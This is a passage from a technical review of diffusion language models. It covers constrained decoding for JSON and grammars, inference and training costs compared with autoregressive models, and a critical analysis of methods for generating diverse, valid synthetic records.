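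Output length can also cause format errors, because the program usually sets it before generation starts. If a record needs more tokens than there are masks, its closing bracket doesn't fit. If it needs fewer, the remaining space must be padded. The diffusion model PLAID always produces an exact number of tokens, so *Continuous Diffusion Models Can Obey Formal Syntax* (2026) allows any padding before and after the JSON.

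Training can also reduce format errors, though it cannot guarantee valid output. On common JSON benchmarks, LLaDA follows the schema in 88% to 96% of outputs, and in nearly 100% after reinforcement learning, according to *DACA-GRPO* (2026). The paper attributes these scores to shallow schemas and builds a harder test. On that test, adherence was up to 14 percentage points higher with the paper's training method than with ordinary reinforcement learning.

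### Masking illegal tokens from left to right

Constrained decoding guarantees valid output by restricting which tokens the program can draw. For an autoregressive model, a parser reads the text so far and marks every token that still allows a valid ending. The program sets the probability of all other tokens to zero, rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one, and draws as usual.

The parser and the model divide text differently, which complicates enforcing valid output. A parser reads units such as names, numbers and brackets, while a model's token may contain several of these units or only part of one. *Flexible and Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding* (2025) explains how to translate between the two. Much of this translation can be done in advance, and *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) reports that its method generally adds negligible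 time during generation.

Masking guarantees valid output but can distort the model's distribution. *The Parser Already Knows* (2026) illustrates this with a grammar of 17 valid strings that are all equally likely under the model. One such grammar allows 00000 and the 16 five-digit strings of 0s and 1s that begin with 1. If the model draws each digit with even odds, each valid string should have a probability of 1/17, or 5.9%. But masking produces 00000 half the time, because it leaves the odds even for the first digit, where both 0 and 1 are legal, and allows only 0s after a first 0.

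| | 00000 | Each of the other 16 | Equally likely answers with the same entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model restricted to valid strings | 5.9% | 5.9% | 17 |
| Token-by-token masking | 50% | 3.1% | 8 |

Here the constraint cuts diversity by more than half, even though every valid string remains possible. Masking does not account for how likely the model is to complete a valid string after each token. After an initial 0, an unconstrained model would complete a valid string only one time in 16.

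*Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that multiplying each token's probability by this chance of a valid ending restores the correct distribution. In the example, the weights of 0 and 1 become 1/32 and 1/2, which gives 0 its correct probability of 1/17. Calculating the chance exactly for a real autoregressive model would require running the network on every possible continuation, so most systems don't correct the distortion.

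### Constraining a text with gaps

A diffusion model may draw tokens at several positions at once, with masks between them, so a list of legal next tokens is not enough to guarantee valid output. Dang and Ermon (2026), in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata*, give the example of a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are valid, so a full stop is legal at either position, but drawing one at both gives "..", which is invalid.

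Suresh, Banerjee and colleagues (2025), in *DINGO*, handle any format that a regular expression can describe. They turn the expression into a finite automaton, a machine that moves between a limited number of states as it reads tokens. For every position $i$ and state $q$, DINGO stores $W[i,q]$, the probability of the most likely sequence of $i$ tokens that leads to that state:

$$W[i,q] = \max_{q'} \; W[i-1,q'] \times \max_{v:\, q' \to q} p_i(v)$$

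The inner maximum runs over tokens $v$ that move the machine from $q'$ to $q$. At the end of the block, DINGO picks the most probable state from which a valid ending is still possible and traces back the tokens that led there. The computation grows linearly with block length, even though the number of possible strings grows exponentially.

Suppose only matching pairs of brackets are valid, and a model gives "[" a 60% probability and "{" 40% at one position, and "]" 30% and "}" 70% at the next.

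| Method | [ ] | { } | Mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent draws | 18% | 28% | 54% |
| Masking from left to right | 60% | 40% | 0% |
| DINGO | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Exact sampling from valid pairs | 39% | 61% | 0% |

Suresh and colleagues describe DINGO as preserving the model's distribution, but it returns only the single most probable valid string. This is useful when one answer is enough, but it provides no within-prompt diversity because running DINGO again on the same prompt gives the same answer.

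The tests used 64 passes for 128 tokens. The table shows the percentage of outputs that were valid JSON and matched the schema. "Position-by-position masking" applies the autoregressive method across each block.

| Model | No constraint | Position-by-position masking | DINGO |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, base | 57 | 80 | 100 |
| LLaDA, instruction-tuned | 87 | 78 | 100 |
| Dream, base | 15 | 23 | 100 |
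| Dream, instruction-tuned | 85 | 30 | 100 |

Position-by-position masking made both tuned models worse, because it can produce a valid start to a record but never complete it. DINGO added at most 3% to the running time, after some preparation for each expression.

Dang and Ermon replace the maximum with a sum, which allows exact sampling. A backward pass through the automaton adds up the probability of all valid endings from each state, and a forward pass then draws tokens in proportion to their own probability times that total. The same correction removes the distortion in autoregressive models. It takes little compute here because one network evaluation gives independent probabilities for all positions. Rearranging the calculation as a tree reduces the number of sequential steps from $L$ to about $\log_2 L$, or from 256 to 8.

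Exact sampling also corrects factorisation error that comes from the format. For the five pairs of brackets with even odds, it makes all 32 valid combinations equally likely in a single pass. It cannot restore dependencies between words that the format doesn't specify, so a drinks order can be valid JSON and still contain "green coffee". The sampling is also exact only within each pass, and sampling exactly from the model's full distribution over valid texts remains intractable.

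On BFCL-Live, a test of writing function calls, the constraint raised Dream's accuracy from 63.9% to 71.5% under greedy decoding and from 22.3% to 69.0% under random sampling, and it added less than 5% to the running time. Switching from greedy decoding to random sampling for variety therefore lowered accuracy by 2.5 points with the constraint, compared with 41.6 points without it.

Regular expressions cannot describe brackets nested to any depth, which programming languages and general JSON allow. Describing these languages requires a context-free grammar, whose rules can refer to themselves. In *Constrained Decoding of Diffusion LLMs with Context-Free Grammars*, Mündler, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) accept a proposed token only if the remaining gaps can still be filled to make the whole text valid. The partial C++ program `int □ () { □ 2; }` passes because it can be completed as `int main()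 { return 2; }`. Inserting `foo` in the first gap would also pass, but `foo()` would fail because the parentheses are already there.

If a token fails, the program draws another. After 100 failures, it stops sampling from the model and inserts a random valid completion. The table shows results in percent for 32 passes and 256 tokens. "Correct" means that a JSON record matched the reference answer or that a C++ program passed its tests.

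| Model and task | Valid, no constraint | Valid, constraint | Valid, constraint and random completion | Correct, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, JSON | 77.6 | 88.8 | 100.0 | 43.1 → 49.3 |
| Dream, JSON | 22.7 | 45.4 | 100.0 | 7.4 → 14.4 |
| LLaDA, C++ | 13.3 | 36.1 | 99.7 | 3.8 → 5.3 |
| Dream, C++ | 40.5 | 58.7 | 99.4 | 6.6 → 9.5 |

The near-perfect validity depends heavily on the random completions, which seldom make an answer correct. The median answer took only 0.1 seconds longer, but slowdowns reached 7.8 seconds.

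The check assumes that a gap can hold text of any length, so it can approve a token that leaves one mask where a valid ending needs three. *Lookahead-then-Verify* (2026) also works with context-free grammars but uses the network's predictions for the remaining masks to check proposals more reliably. *DConstrain* (2026) points out that methods of this kind, which draw tokens independently and reject failures, return neither the most probable valid text nor an exact sample. Their effect on diversity is therefore hard to predict.

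Some rules, such as those for the rows and columns of a Sudoku, link distant positions in ways that a chain of states handles badly. *Constraints Are Graphs, Not Chains* (2026) represents such rules as a graph and finds valid outputs exactly. Across nine benchmarks, the graph method produced valid outputs 100% of the time, compared with between 0% and 79% for independent decoding. However, in a test where one JSON field contained free text, only 23% to 30% of the records were the ones requested, even though the models chose the right length for the field in at least 98% of records.

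### Filling in a template

Diffusion has an advantage when part of the output is known in advance. To extract a person's details, for example, a program can write the braces, keys and quotation marks of a JSON record before the first pass and leave masks only for the values. The model then doesn't have to match brackets or reproduce keys. *Unveiling the Potential of Diffusion Large Language Model in Controllable Generation* (2025) calls this schema scaffolding. The fixed text also replaces the schema description in the prompt, which makes the prompt much shorter.

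An autoregressive system can also insert fixed keys, since a grammar often allows only one continuation. But when the model generates an early value, it can't condition on later values, and it can condition on later keys only if they are in the prompt. A diffusion model conditions on the whole template from the start and can begin with the value it predicts with the most confidence.

Autoregressive models can struggle to fill gaps when they work from left to right, even if they were trained for the task. Mündler and colleagues removed random spans from C++ programs and had five models trained to fill gaps restore them. Averaged over the models, the syntax was valid in 91% of completions with one gap, 59% with two and 29% with three. Constraints raised these figures to 99.5%, 97% and 91%. The researchers did not test diffusion models on the same gaps, so the results do not show how much better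 those models would do.

A template prevents errors only in the fixed parts of a record. A stray quotation mark inside a value can still break the record, and the program has to reserve enough masks for each value. Constraining the values as well would prevent stray quotation marks, but the program would still need a way to vary the length to avoid reserving too few masks.

### Formats, constraints and diversity

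Asking for a format can reduce diversity even when the decoder doesn't enforce it. *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models* (2026) used prompts with no wrong answers and found that models gave less varied answers when asked for structured output. No grammar restricted the tokens, so the distortion from masking cannot explain the result. The request itself seems to shift the model towards more standard answers.

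In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) found a related effect from chat templates, the markers that label each speaker's turn for an instruction-tuned model. They fine-tuned the same model with several kinds of template and tested it on stories and other open-ended writing. Diversity depended mainly on whether the template contained structural markers, and minimal formatting gave the most varied outputs. Raising the temperature did not remove the effect.

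For diffusion models, studies of constrained decoding report validity, accuracy and running time, but not how much valid answers vary across repeated samples. Exact sampling should preserve more variety than DINGO, but testing this would require comparing the valid outputs with and without the constraint. Schema scaffolding needs a separate test because it removes the request for JSON from the prompt but leaves the braces and keys in the model's input, where they might have the same narrowing effect.

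## The computing cost of diffusion and left-to-right generation

A diffusion model that commits several tokens at a time needs fewer passes than an autoregressive model, but each pass takes more computation. Which is more efficient to run depends mainly on how many requests share the hardware.

### What one pass costs

Each layer of a language model computes numbers called keys and values for every token, and other tokens use them as input. In an autoregressive model, a token takes input only from the tokens before it. Those tokens never change, so their keys and values stay the same, and the program can store them in a KV cache. After processing the prompt once, the program processes only the newest token in each pass.

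In a plain diffusion model such as LLaDA, every token takes input from the tokens on both sides. Committing one token changes the keys and values of all the others, so every pass has to process the whole text again, including the prompt.

A token evaluation is the processing of one token in one pass of the network. An autoregressive model writes 256 tokens in 256 passes, with 256 token evaluations. A diffusion model that fills the same 256 positions in 32 passes makes an eighth as many passes but needs 32 × 256, or 8,192, token evaluations, which is 32 times as many.

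Processing more tokens in a pass requires more calculation but does not always take longer. The chip has to load the model's weights from memory in every pass. If the pass contains only one token, loading takes nearly all the time and most of the chip's arithmetic capacity is idle. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one graphics card, loading and calculation take equal time at about 200 operations per byte loaded. A weight usually takes up two bytes and needs two operations per token, so a pass over 200 tokens takes about as long as a pass over one.

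The table applies this to the example. One unit of time is the time needed to load the weights once, during which the chip can also process 200 tokens.

| | Autoregressive | Diffusion, 32 passes |
|---|---|---|
| Token evaluations per answer | 256 | 8,192 |
| Time for one request | 256 | 41 |
| Time for 200 requests together | 256 | 8,192 |

A single user gets the diffusion model's answer about six times sooner. With 200 requests at once, each autoregressive pass generates one token for every request and takes no longer than it would for a single request. The diffusion model uses the chip's full computing capacity on one request, so 200 requests take 200 times as long. In this example, the autoregressive model is faster once there are seven simultaneous requests. Bulk data generation usually involves far more than seven, because thousands of prompts are ready at the start and nobody is waiting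 for any particular answer.

The example leaves out the time needed to read the KV cache. Every request has its own cache, which grows with the text. Kim and colleagues found that long prompts reduce the benefit of batching for both kinds of model.

The example also assumes that 32 passes are enough, but using few passes causes format errors. Peng, Liu and colleagues (2025) note in *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* that LLaDA works best with about one pass per token. With 256 passes, the diffusion model would take 328 units and be slower even for a single user.

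Counting network evaluations is therefore a fair way to compare samplers on the same diffusion model, as in the earlier comparisons of pass rates. The count is misleading when comparing a diffusion model with a left-to-right model, because one evaluation may process a single token or the entire text.

### Blocks and caches

Block diffusion makes the cache usable again. Finished blocks take no input from later ones, so the program can store their keys and values and reuse them when writing the current block. Suppose the program writes 256 tokens in eight blocks of 32, with four passes per block. After each block except the last, it needs another pass to compute that block's keys and values. The total is 39 passes of 32 tokens each, or 1,248 token evaluations.

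Fast-dLLM brings a similar saving to LLaDA and Dream without retraining them. *The Bitter Lesson of Diffusion Language Models for Agentic Workflows* (2026) explains that Fast-dLLM stores the keys and values of the prompt and finished blocks, reuses them while it fills the current block, and recomputes them only when it moves to the next block. A version called DualCache also stores the keys and values of the masked blocks further right. The cache is approximate because the exact keys and values change whenever the program commits a token.

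The next table compares the methods, assuming that Fast-dLLM uses DualCache and that the cache refresh is also the first of the four passes in each block.

| Method | Passes | Token evaluations | Token evaluations with a 1,000-token prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | 256 | 256 | about 1,250 |
| Plain diffusion | 32 | 8,192 | about 40,200 |
| Diffusion with approximate cache | 32 | 2,816 | about 10,800 |
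| Block diffusion | 39 | 1,248 | about 2,250 |

By the same arithmetic, and with no prompt, block diffusion would be faster than the autoregressive model for up to about 40 simultaneous requests, compared with six for plain diffusion.

Fast-dLLM also saves passes by using a confidence threshold. In one variant, the threshold rises with the number of tokens. The program commits the $n$ surest tokens, for the largest $n$ that satisfies

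$$(n+1)(1-c_n) < \gamma$$

where $c_n$ is the probability of the least sure of them. If $\gamma$ is 0.5, committing four tokens together requires a probability above 0.9 for each, and committing nine requires one above 0.95.

### Measured speed

Peng and colleagues timed three models of similar size on one graphics card: the autoregressive LLaMA 3.1, the diffusion model LLaDA, and the block diffusion model Fast-dLLM v2. When the diffusion models committed about one token per pass, LLaMA was the fastest at nearly every text length and batch size, and LLaDA was the slowest. For 64-token answers, lengthening the prompt from 40 to 920 tokens cut LLaDA's speed by about 75% and that of the other two models by about 10%.

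Committing several tokens per pass raised the block diffusion model's speed for one request from 46 to as much as 142 tokens per second, faster than LLaMA. LLaDA reached about 80 tokens per second with the same technique and was also faster than LLaMA at some lengths when the prompt was short. The advantage disappeared quickly as the batch grew, and LLaMA overtook the block diffusion model at more than four simultaneous requests with the short prompt, or more than two with the long one. LLaDA's total output fell with larger batches when it committed tokens in parallel, but rose when it used DualCache instead.

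Kim and colleagues also found that approximate caching made LLaDA two to three times faster than plain diffusion, but at one token per pass it was still slower than an autoregressive model. With short prompts, the autoregressive model's total output kept growing as the number of simultaneous requests rose to 16, while LLaDA's levelled off at about eight.

These crossover points are far below the 40 requests in the idealised example. *Introspective Diffusion Language Models* (Yu, Jian and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why block diffusion does badly under load. First, each finished block needs an extra pass to store it. With blocks of four tokens, even a model that fills a whole block in one pass therefore can't average more than two tokens per pass. Second, requests that share a batch have to wait for the slowest one. If three requests' current blocks need 3, 4 and 10 passes, the first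 two have to wait for the third.

Their own model, I-DLM, avoids both problems by letting tokens take input only from the left. In each pass, the network drafts several new tokens and also computes the left-to-right probabilities of the tokens it drafted in the previous pass. If the network drafted a token $x$ with probability $q(x)$ and its left-to-right probability is $p(x)$, the program keeps it with probability

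$$\min\left(1, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)$$

Suppose the network drafts "tea" 80% of the time, but the left-to-right probability of "tea" is 60%. The program keeps "tea" three times in four, which gives 60% overall, and replaces the rejected drafts with words the network drafts too rarely. The finished text follows the left-to-right distribution exactly, so the method is faster without changing diversity.

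With 16 to 32 simultaneous requests, I-DLM produced 2.2 to 3.8 times as much text per second as LLaDA2.1-mini, a diffusion model with twice as many parameters. These are the developers' own measurements.

I-DLM's check comes from speculative decoding, in which a small, fast model drafts tokens and a large autoregressive model verifies them all in one pass. The drafter can be a diffusion model. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt E4B 4GB* (2026) describes an autoregressive model that ran 2.7 to 2.9 times faster with a diffusion drafter called DFlash when handling eight simultaneous requests. Diffusion can therefore speed up an autoregressive model, but the model's mode collapse remains.

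### Diffusion models in use

Companies have released several large diffusion models since LLaDA and Dream:

- Ant Group's LLaDA 2 series reaches 100 billion parameters, as Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) describe in *LLaDA2.0*. The next version has a fast mode that commits 5.9 tokens per pass and a quality mode that commits 3.6, according to *LLaDA2.1* (2026). Average benchmark scores were 72.3 and 73.5.
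- NVIDIA's models in *Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion* (2026) have 3, 8 and 14 billion parameters and can write either by diffusion or from left to right.
- Inception, a startup, released Mercury 2 in February 2026 without publishing its weights.
- Google DeepMind first showed Gemini Diffusion as an experimental demo, with a stated speed of 1,479 tokens per second, according to The Decoder's *Google's new open model DiffusionGemma generates text from noise*. It then released DiffusionGemma, whose weights anyone can download.

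A newer 8-billion-parameter model, iLLaDA, keeps LLaDA's fully two-sided design. In *Improved Large Language Diffusion Models* (2026), it had a better average score than both LLaDA and Dream.

Most of the speeds below come from the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), so a competitor measured the other companies' models. These speeds are for one request at a time, except for Mercury 2, which ran on its provider's servers under unknown load.

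| Model | Tokens per second | Hardware | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 1,456 | One H100 | Google DeepMind |
| Mercury 2 | 987 | Undisclosed | Artificial Analysis |
| Mercury 2 | 547 to 600 | Undisclosed | Google DeepMind |
| LLaDA2.1-flash, 100 billion parameters | 375 | Eight B200s | Google DeepMind |
| Nemotron-Labs-Diffusion, 14 billion parameters | 49 | One H100 | Google DeepMind |

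Inception reports that Mercury 2 generates about 1,000 tokens per second, close to the median measured by Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company. DeepMind got its lower estimate by timing requests through a public API and separating out the fixed delay and the time spent reading the prompt. Different servers or prompts could explain the gap. DiffusionGemma also ran with 8-bit weights, while the LLaDA and Nemotron models ran with 16-bit weights, which typically accounts for a factor of about 1.5 in speed.

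DiffusionGemma allows the closest comparison with left-to-right generation, because DeepMind made it by retraining Gemma 4, an autoregressive model with the same architecture. DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of masks, and can change any token in the current block of 256 until the block is finished. It needs about 12 passes per block and produces almost 20 tokens per pass. On the same chip, Gemma 4 generates 204 tokens per second, or 303 with speculative decoding.

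DiffusionGemma generates 20 tokens per pass, but each pass takes 3.2 times as long on the chip as a pass in left-to-right generation, so the speedup is less than 20 times. Its passes take longer partly because the chip has to load many more weights. Each layer contains 128 groups of weights called experts. A single token uses 8 of them, while a block of 256 tokens uses about 84 in total.

Gemma 4 starts to produce more total text than DiffusionGemma at about 32 simultaneous requests. DeepMind hadn't yet optimised DiffusionGemma for large batches, so this threshold could change. Long prompts might also favour diffusion, since DiffusionGemma reads the KV cache once for every 20 tokens, while Gemma 4 reads it for every token. DeepMind has not tested this under realistic traffic.

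DiffusionGemma's speed comes with some loss of accuracy. It scored 69.1% on both the 2026 AIME mathematics contest and a programming benchmark, while Gemma 4 scored 88.3% and 77.1%. When DiffusionGemma's retrained network generated text from left to right, it scored 84.2% and 71.4%, so most of the loss on the mathematics problems comes from generating by diffusion.

The methods that make DiffusionGemma fast may also make its output less diverse. Much of the speed comes from a training stage that combines reinforcement learning with training the model to use fewer passes. This stage raised the number of tokens per pass from 5 to nearly 20, largely by lowering the entropy of the model's predictions. The sampler also lowers the temperature from 0.8 to 0.4 as it fills a block, and accepts the tokens with the lowest entropy first. The published benchmarks measure accuracy and speed but not variety,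 so it is unknown whether DiffusionGemma's answers vary more or less than Gemma 4's.

Speed and diversity conflict in a similar way in other open models. In *How To Build A Modern Diffusion Language Model*, Kuleshov, Arriola and colleagues (2026) note that every open diffusion model uses confidence or entropy to decide which tokens to commit. With such rules, a prompt with many good answers should take more passes than one with a single obvious answer. DiffusionGemma filled in a JSON record from a short text in two passes.

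### The cost of training

A diffusion model needs more computation than an autoregressive model to predict text equally well because it has to train on more tokens. Each training step takes about the same amount of computation for both, and Vicentino's two small models processed nearly the same number of tokens per second. *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* (Prabhudesai et al., 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that a diffusion model may need up to 16 times as much computation when each training text is used only once. Kuleshov and colleagues add that later methods have made training more efficient.

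The factor of 16 probably overstates the practical disadvantage. Nie and colleagues trained LLaDA and autoregressive models on the same data and found similar overall results on six tasks for the same amount of computation.

Developers can avoid most of the computation needed to train a diffusion model from scratch by converting a finished autoregressive model. DeepMind used less than 10% of Gemma 4's training tokens to make DiffusionGemma, and Yu and colleagues converted an 8-billion-parameter model with only 4.5 billion tokens. A converted model may also inherit the original's output patterns, including any lack of variety. DeepMind started from a post-trained version of Gemma 4, and models tend to lose much of their variety during post-training.

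### Learning from scarce data

Diffusion models benefit more than autoregressive models from training repeatedly on the same text. An autoregressive model learns almost as much from repeated text as from new text for up to about four passes through the data, and then the benefit fades. Prabhudesai and colleagues found that masked diffusion models keep improving over more passes, and overtake autoregressive models trained on the same limited data once training computation passes a critical threshold.

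Ni, Liu and colleagues (2025) found the same crossover in *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners*. It comes later with more or better data, and earlier with larger models. In their largest test, a diffusion model with 1.7 billion parameters overtook an autoregressive model trained under the same conditions. Both made about 150 passes over 10 billion tokens of Python code, or 1.5 trillion tokens in total. Another diffusion model, with 1 billion parameters, trained on only 1 billion different tokens and scored above 56% on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and above 33% on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. Guessing would score 25% on each.

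One likely reason is that masking creates many different training examples from each text. A ten-token sentence gives an autoregressive model the same ten prediction tasks on every pass. A diffusion model can train on that sentence with any of 1,023 combinations of masked positions, so it takes much longer to memorise it. Vicentino's small experiment fits this explanation, since only the autoregressive model began to overfit.

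If varied exercises are the cause, adding noise to autoregressive training should help too. Ni, Liu and colleagues added noise to the input or the parameters and found that it helped but did not close the gap with diffusion models. *What Makes Diffusion Language Models Super Data Learners?* (2025), however, attributes most of the advantage to hiding tokens during training. It reports that autoregressive models do as well or better with dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network, and weight decay, which keeps the weights small.

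Both results could be correct, because the studies used different kinds of noise and the right amount of each may depend on the model and the number of passes. In both studies, standard autoregressive training made poor use of repeated data. It is still unclear whether a well-regularised autoregressive model can match diffusion after a hundred passes or more. Finding out would require tuning the regularisation separately for each model size and number of passes. Dieleman (2026), in *Continuous diffusion language models*, still expects data efficiency to become a more important advantage of diffusion in the long term. For now, the advantage matters most to developers who have little text in their field and plenty of computing power.

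## Diversity and validity in generated JSON and tabular records

Developers often use language models to generate JSON records and table rows when they lack training data or cannot share the real data. A record that doesn't parse is useless, and a dataset of near-identical records is not much better. Khanal, Ranade and colleagues (2026) put the usual claim most directly in *Agents of Diffusion*: autoregressive models keep to the required structure but repeat themselves, while diffusion models vary more but break the format. Their system tries to produce records that are both valid and varied.

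### Improving the prompt in rounds

LLaDA writes the records, and its weights never change. Autoregressive models improve the prompt it works from. Each round has four steps:

1. LLaDA generates JSON from the current prompt.
2. An ordinary program scores the output for diversity, novelty, entropy, perplexity and similarity to real records, and turns each score into a short sentence.
3. An autoregressive judge reads these sentences, answers yes-or-no questions (for example, whether the JSON is valid) and criticises the output.
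4. An autoregressive optimiser rewrites the prompt in response.

In one example, the vague prompt "Generate travel details" becomes a request that names the required fields and the date format. The optimisation loop usually finishes within five rounds of about two minutes each. Khanal and colleagues describe it as reinforcement learning with updates to the optimiser's parameters, but they explain in the appendix how to reproduce it without changing any weights, which makes it closer to automated prompt writing. They also prove that the prompts converge on the best one, but the proof assumes that the reward near that prompt is smooth and has a single peak. There is little reason to expect this, because changes of wording are discrete.

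The tests used four datasets: MultiWOZ (booking dialogues), Super-NaturalInstructions and Self-Instruct (instructions with responses), and TruthfulQA (questions that invite false answers). The baselines were eight autoregressive models with a single prompt, LLaDA alone, two older diffusion systems (Diffusion-LM and DiffLM), three prompt-optimisation methods for autoregressive models, and UniGen, which checks outputs against rules. The table gives some averages. "Fields copied" is the share of fields that exactly match the reference data.

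| System | Similarity | Diversity | Task success | Fields copied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1 8B | 0.86 | 0.42 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 0.87 | 0.41 | 0.73 | 0.35 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.37 |
| LLaDA alone | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.35 |
| Full system | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.29 |

The paper's discussion gives the full system's diversity as 0.72 rather than 0.82. The higher figure is probably right, because diversity averages 0.82 across the 25 pairings of optimiser and judge that the paper lists. A sample log in the appendix, perhaps from an early round, has a diversity of only 0.29.

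### What task success and diversity measure here

LLaDA alone does about as well on task success as the eight autoregressive models, which average 0.695, and slightly better than all three versions of GPT-4.1. The table therefore gives no sign of a structural weakness in diffusion. It could still hide one, because an output $x_i$ counts as a success only if it passes three tests:

$$\text{Task success} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{Valid}(x_i) \text{ and } \text{Sim}(x_i) > \tau_s \text{ and Distinct-}n(x_i) > \tau_d\big]$$

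Models with different validity rates can get the same score. If 95% of a model's outputs are valid and 73% of those pass the other two tests, it scores 0.69. A model with 73% valid outputs, 95% of which pass the other tests, also scores 0.69. Khanal and colleagues report neither a separate validity rate nor the thresholds $\tau_s$ and $\tau_d$. Since every success must be valid, the table does show that at least 69% of LLaDA's outputs were valid.

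LLaDA also ran with only 12 passes, so a 240-token answer meant committing 20 tokens per pass. Sampling dependent tokens in the same pass is a known cause of broken JSON. More passes might have removed some of the format errors that the judge and optimiser were meant to fix.

The diversity score is Distinct-n within a single output, so it doesn't compare repeated answers to the same prompt. A model could give the same record in a thousand separate answers and still score 1, as long as the record contained no repeated words. When an output contains several records, like the list of five in the appendix, the score reflects some of the variation between them. But every record in a list repeats the same keys, so longer lists tend to score lower.

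Sampling may also explain part of the gap. Khanal and colleagues attribute the autoregressive models' low diversity to "deterministic decoding", which is a choice of sampler rather than a property of left-to-right models.

The full system's lead over LLaDA alone is also hard to interpret. The feedback adjusts the prompt to increase similarity and diversity, which both count towards task success, so task success could have risen from 0.69 to 0.79 without any improvement in validity. Another experiment provides better evidence for diffusion than the main table. It kept the feedback loop but replaced an autoregressive generator with LLaDA, and diversity, novelty and entropy all rose. However, it relies on the same measures, and the two generators' samplers may have differed.

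### Does diffusion always fit the data better?

Khanal and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to prefer diffusion. Their Proposition 1 compares a diffusion model and an autoregressive model trained on the same structured data, whose true distribution is $q$:

$$\text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{diffusion}}) \le \text{KL}(q \,\|\, p_{\text{autoregressive}})$$

They conclude that diffusion covers more of the valid records. However, the inequality fails for an autoregressive model with exact conditional probabilities. By the chain rule, that model's distribution is $q$ itself, so the right-hand side is zero, but factorisation error makes the left-hand side positive whenever a diffusion model draws dependent tokens in the same pass. For one pair of brackets from the earlier example, the left-hand side is 1 bit if the model draws both at once.

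The proof in the appendix avoids this case by adding assumptions. It supposes that no autoregressive model can get its divergence below some floor $\varepsilon_{\text{AR}}$, because left-to-right writing supposedly can't represent the constraints between fields. It then assumes

$$\varepsilon_{\text{diff}} + \delta_{\text{diff}} \le \varepsilon_{\text{AR}} - \delta_{\text{AR}}$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model's approximation error and the two $\delta$ terms allow for imperfect training. The left side is the most the diffusion model's divergence can be, and the right side is the least the autoregressive model's can be. The assumption therefore already contains the conclusion.

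The floor is the weak point, because a network that can learn any conditional distribution has a floor of zero, however the fields depend on each other. The assumption then holds only if all the other terms are also zero, which means that both models are perfect. Real networks have limited capacity and may have a positive floor, but this is equally true of diffusion models. Experiments must determine which kind fits better. In the matched web-text models of Turok and colleagues, the autoregressive model fit better.

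### DiffLM, a hybrid

Although Khanal and colleagues group DiffLM with the diffusion models, it writes its text from left to right. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffLM*, use diffusion only to choose a vector that guides the writing:

1. An encoder compresses each real record into a vector. A small network turns the vector into 64 artificial prompt tokens, and Mistral-7B, an autoregressive model with frozen weights, learns nothing new but reconstructs the record from them one token at a time. Training adjusts the encoder and the small network until the reconstruction is accurate.
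2. A diffusion model learns what the vectors of real records look like, by adding random noise to them and predicting the noise.
3. To generate a record, the diffusion model turns pure noise into a new vector, and Mistral writes the record from it.

The second step is necessary because vectors drawn from a simple bell curve often led to text unrelated to the data.

DiffLM starts each record from a different random vector. The vector is much like the random seeds in the experiments of Nagarajan and colleagues, except that it carries information about the content, so some of the variety enters before Mistral chooses its first token. DiffLM had a task success of only 0.63 in the tests of Khanal and colleagues. Filling in masks cannot be the reason, because DiffLM doesn't use masks.

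Zhou and colleagues tested generated tables by training classifiers on them and measuring the classifiers' accuracy on real data, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. GReaT is a fine-tuned GPT-2, and TabSyn is a diffusion model built for tables. The last column of results shows the average error in the distribution of values in each column of the generated tables, and this average includes a fifth table.

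| Training data | Adult | Default | Magic | Shoppers | Column error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.927 | 0.770 | 0.946 | 0.926 | |
| TabSyn | 0.915 | 0.764 | 0.938 | 0.920 | 1.0% |
| GReaT | 0.913 | 0.755 | 0.888 | 0.902 | 14.2% |
| DiffLM | 0.906 | 0.794 | 0.917 | 0.915 | 8.6% |

DiffLM mostly beats GReaT, but it uses Mistral, which is far larger than GReaT's GPT-2, so the gain may have little to do with diffusion. The results also don't include a validity rate. For all the methods, Zhou and colleagues discarded every JSON output that lacked a required column, and they don't report how many.

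The direct evidence of diversity in the DiffLM paper is a comparison of five sample rows from each method. All five people in GReaT's rows work in the private sector, and four come from the United States. DiffLM's rows look more varied, but none of the five people in them come from the United States, compared with about 90% in the full Adult dataset. A generated table should be as varied as the real data, so too many rare values are as much an error as too few.

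Zhou and colleagues further trained the base version of Mistral-7B on either about 25,000 real Python programs or the same amount of code from DiffLM. The table shows the resulting pass rates in percent.

| Further training | HumanEval, 1 attempt | HumanEval, 100 attempts | MBPP, 1 attempt | MBPP, 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.8 | 56.4 | 37.3 | 59.7 |
| Real code | 28.6 | 54.2 | 27.2 | 48.1 |
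| DiffLM code | 35.4 | 54.4 | 32.7 | 47.4 |

Training on the generated code gave clearly better results than training on real code when the model had a single attempt. With 100 attempts, the two did about equally well, and both did worse than no further training. Part of the gain on HumanEval may also have come from DiffLM's use of the instruction-tuned version of Mistral to generate the code. That model scores 36.1% in one attempt, and the base model may have picked up some of its skill by training on its code.

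The third test used descriptions of software tools. In 100 random pairs, human experts preferred the generated tool 88% of the time and the real one 6%. GPT-4 also rated individual generated tools higher. But when GPT-4 compared all the tools in a category, using criteria that included diversity, it preferred the real set 65% of the time and the generated set 28%.

### Comparing both kinds of model on the same tables

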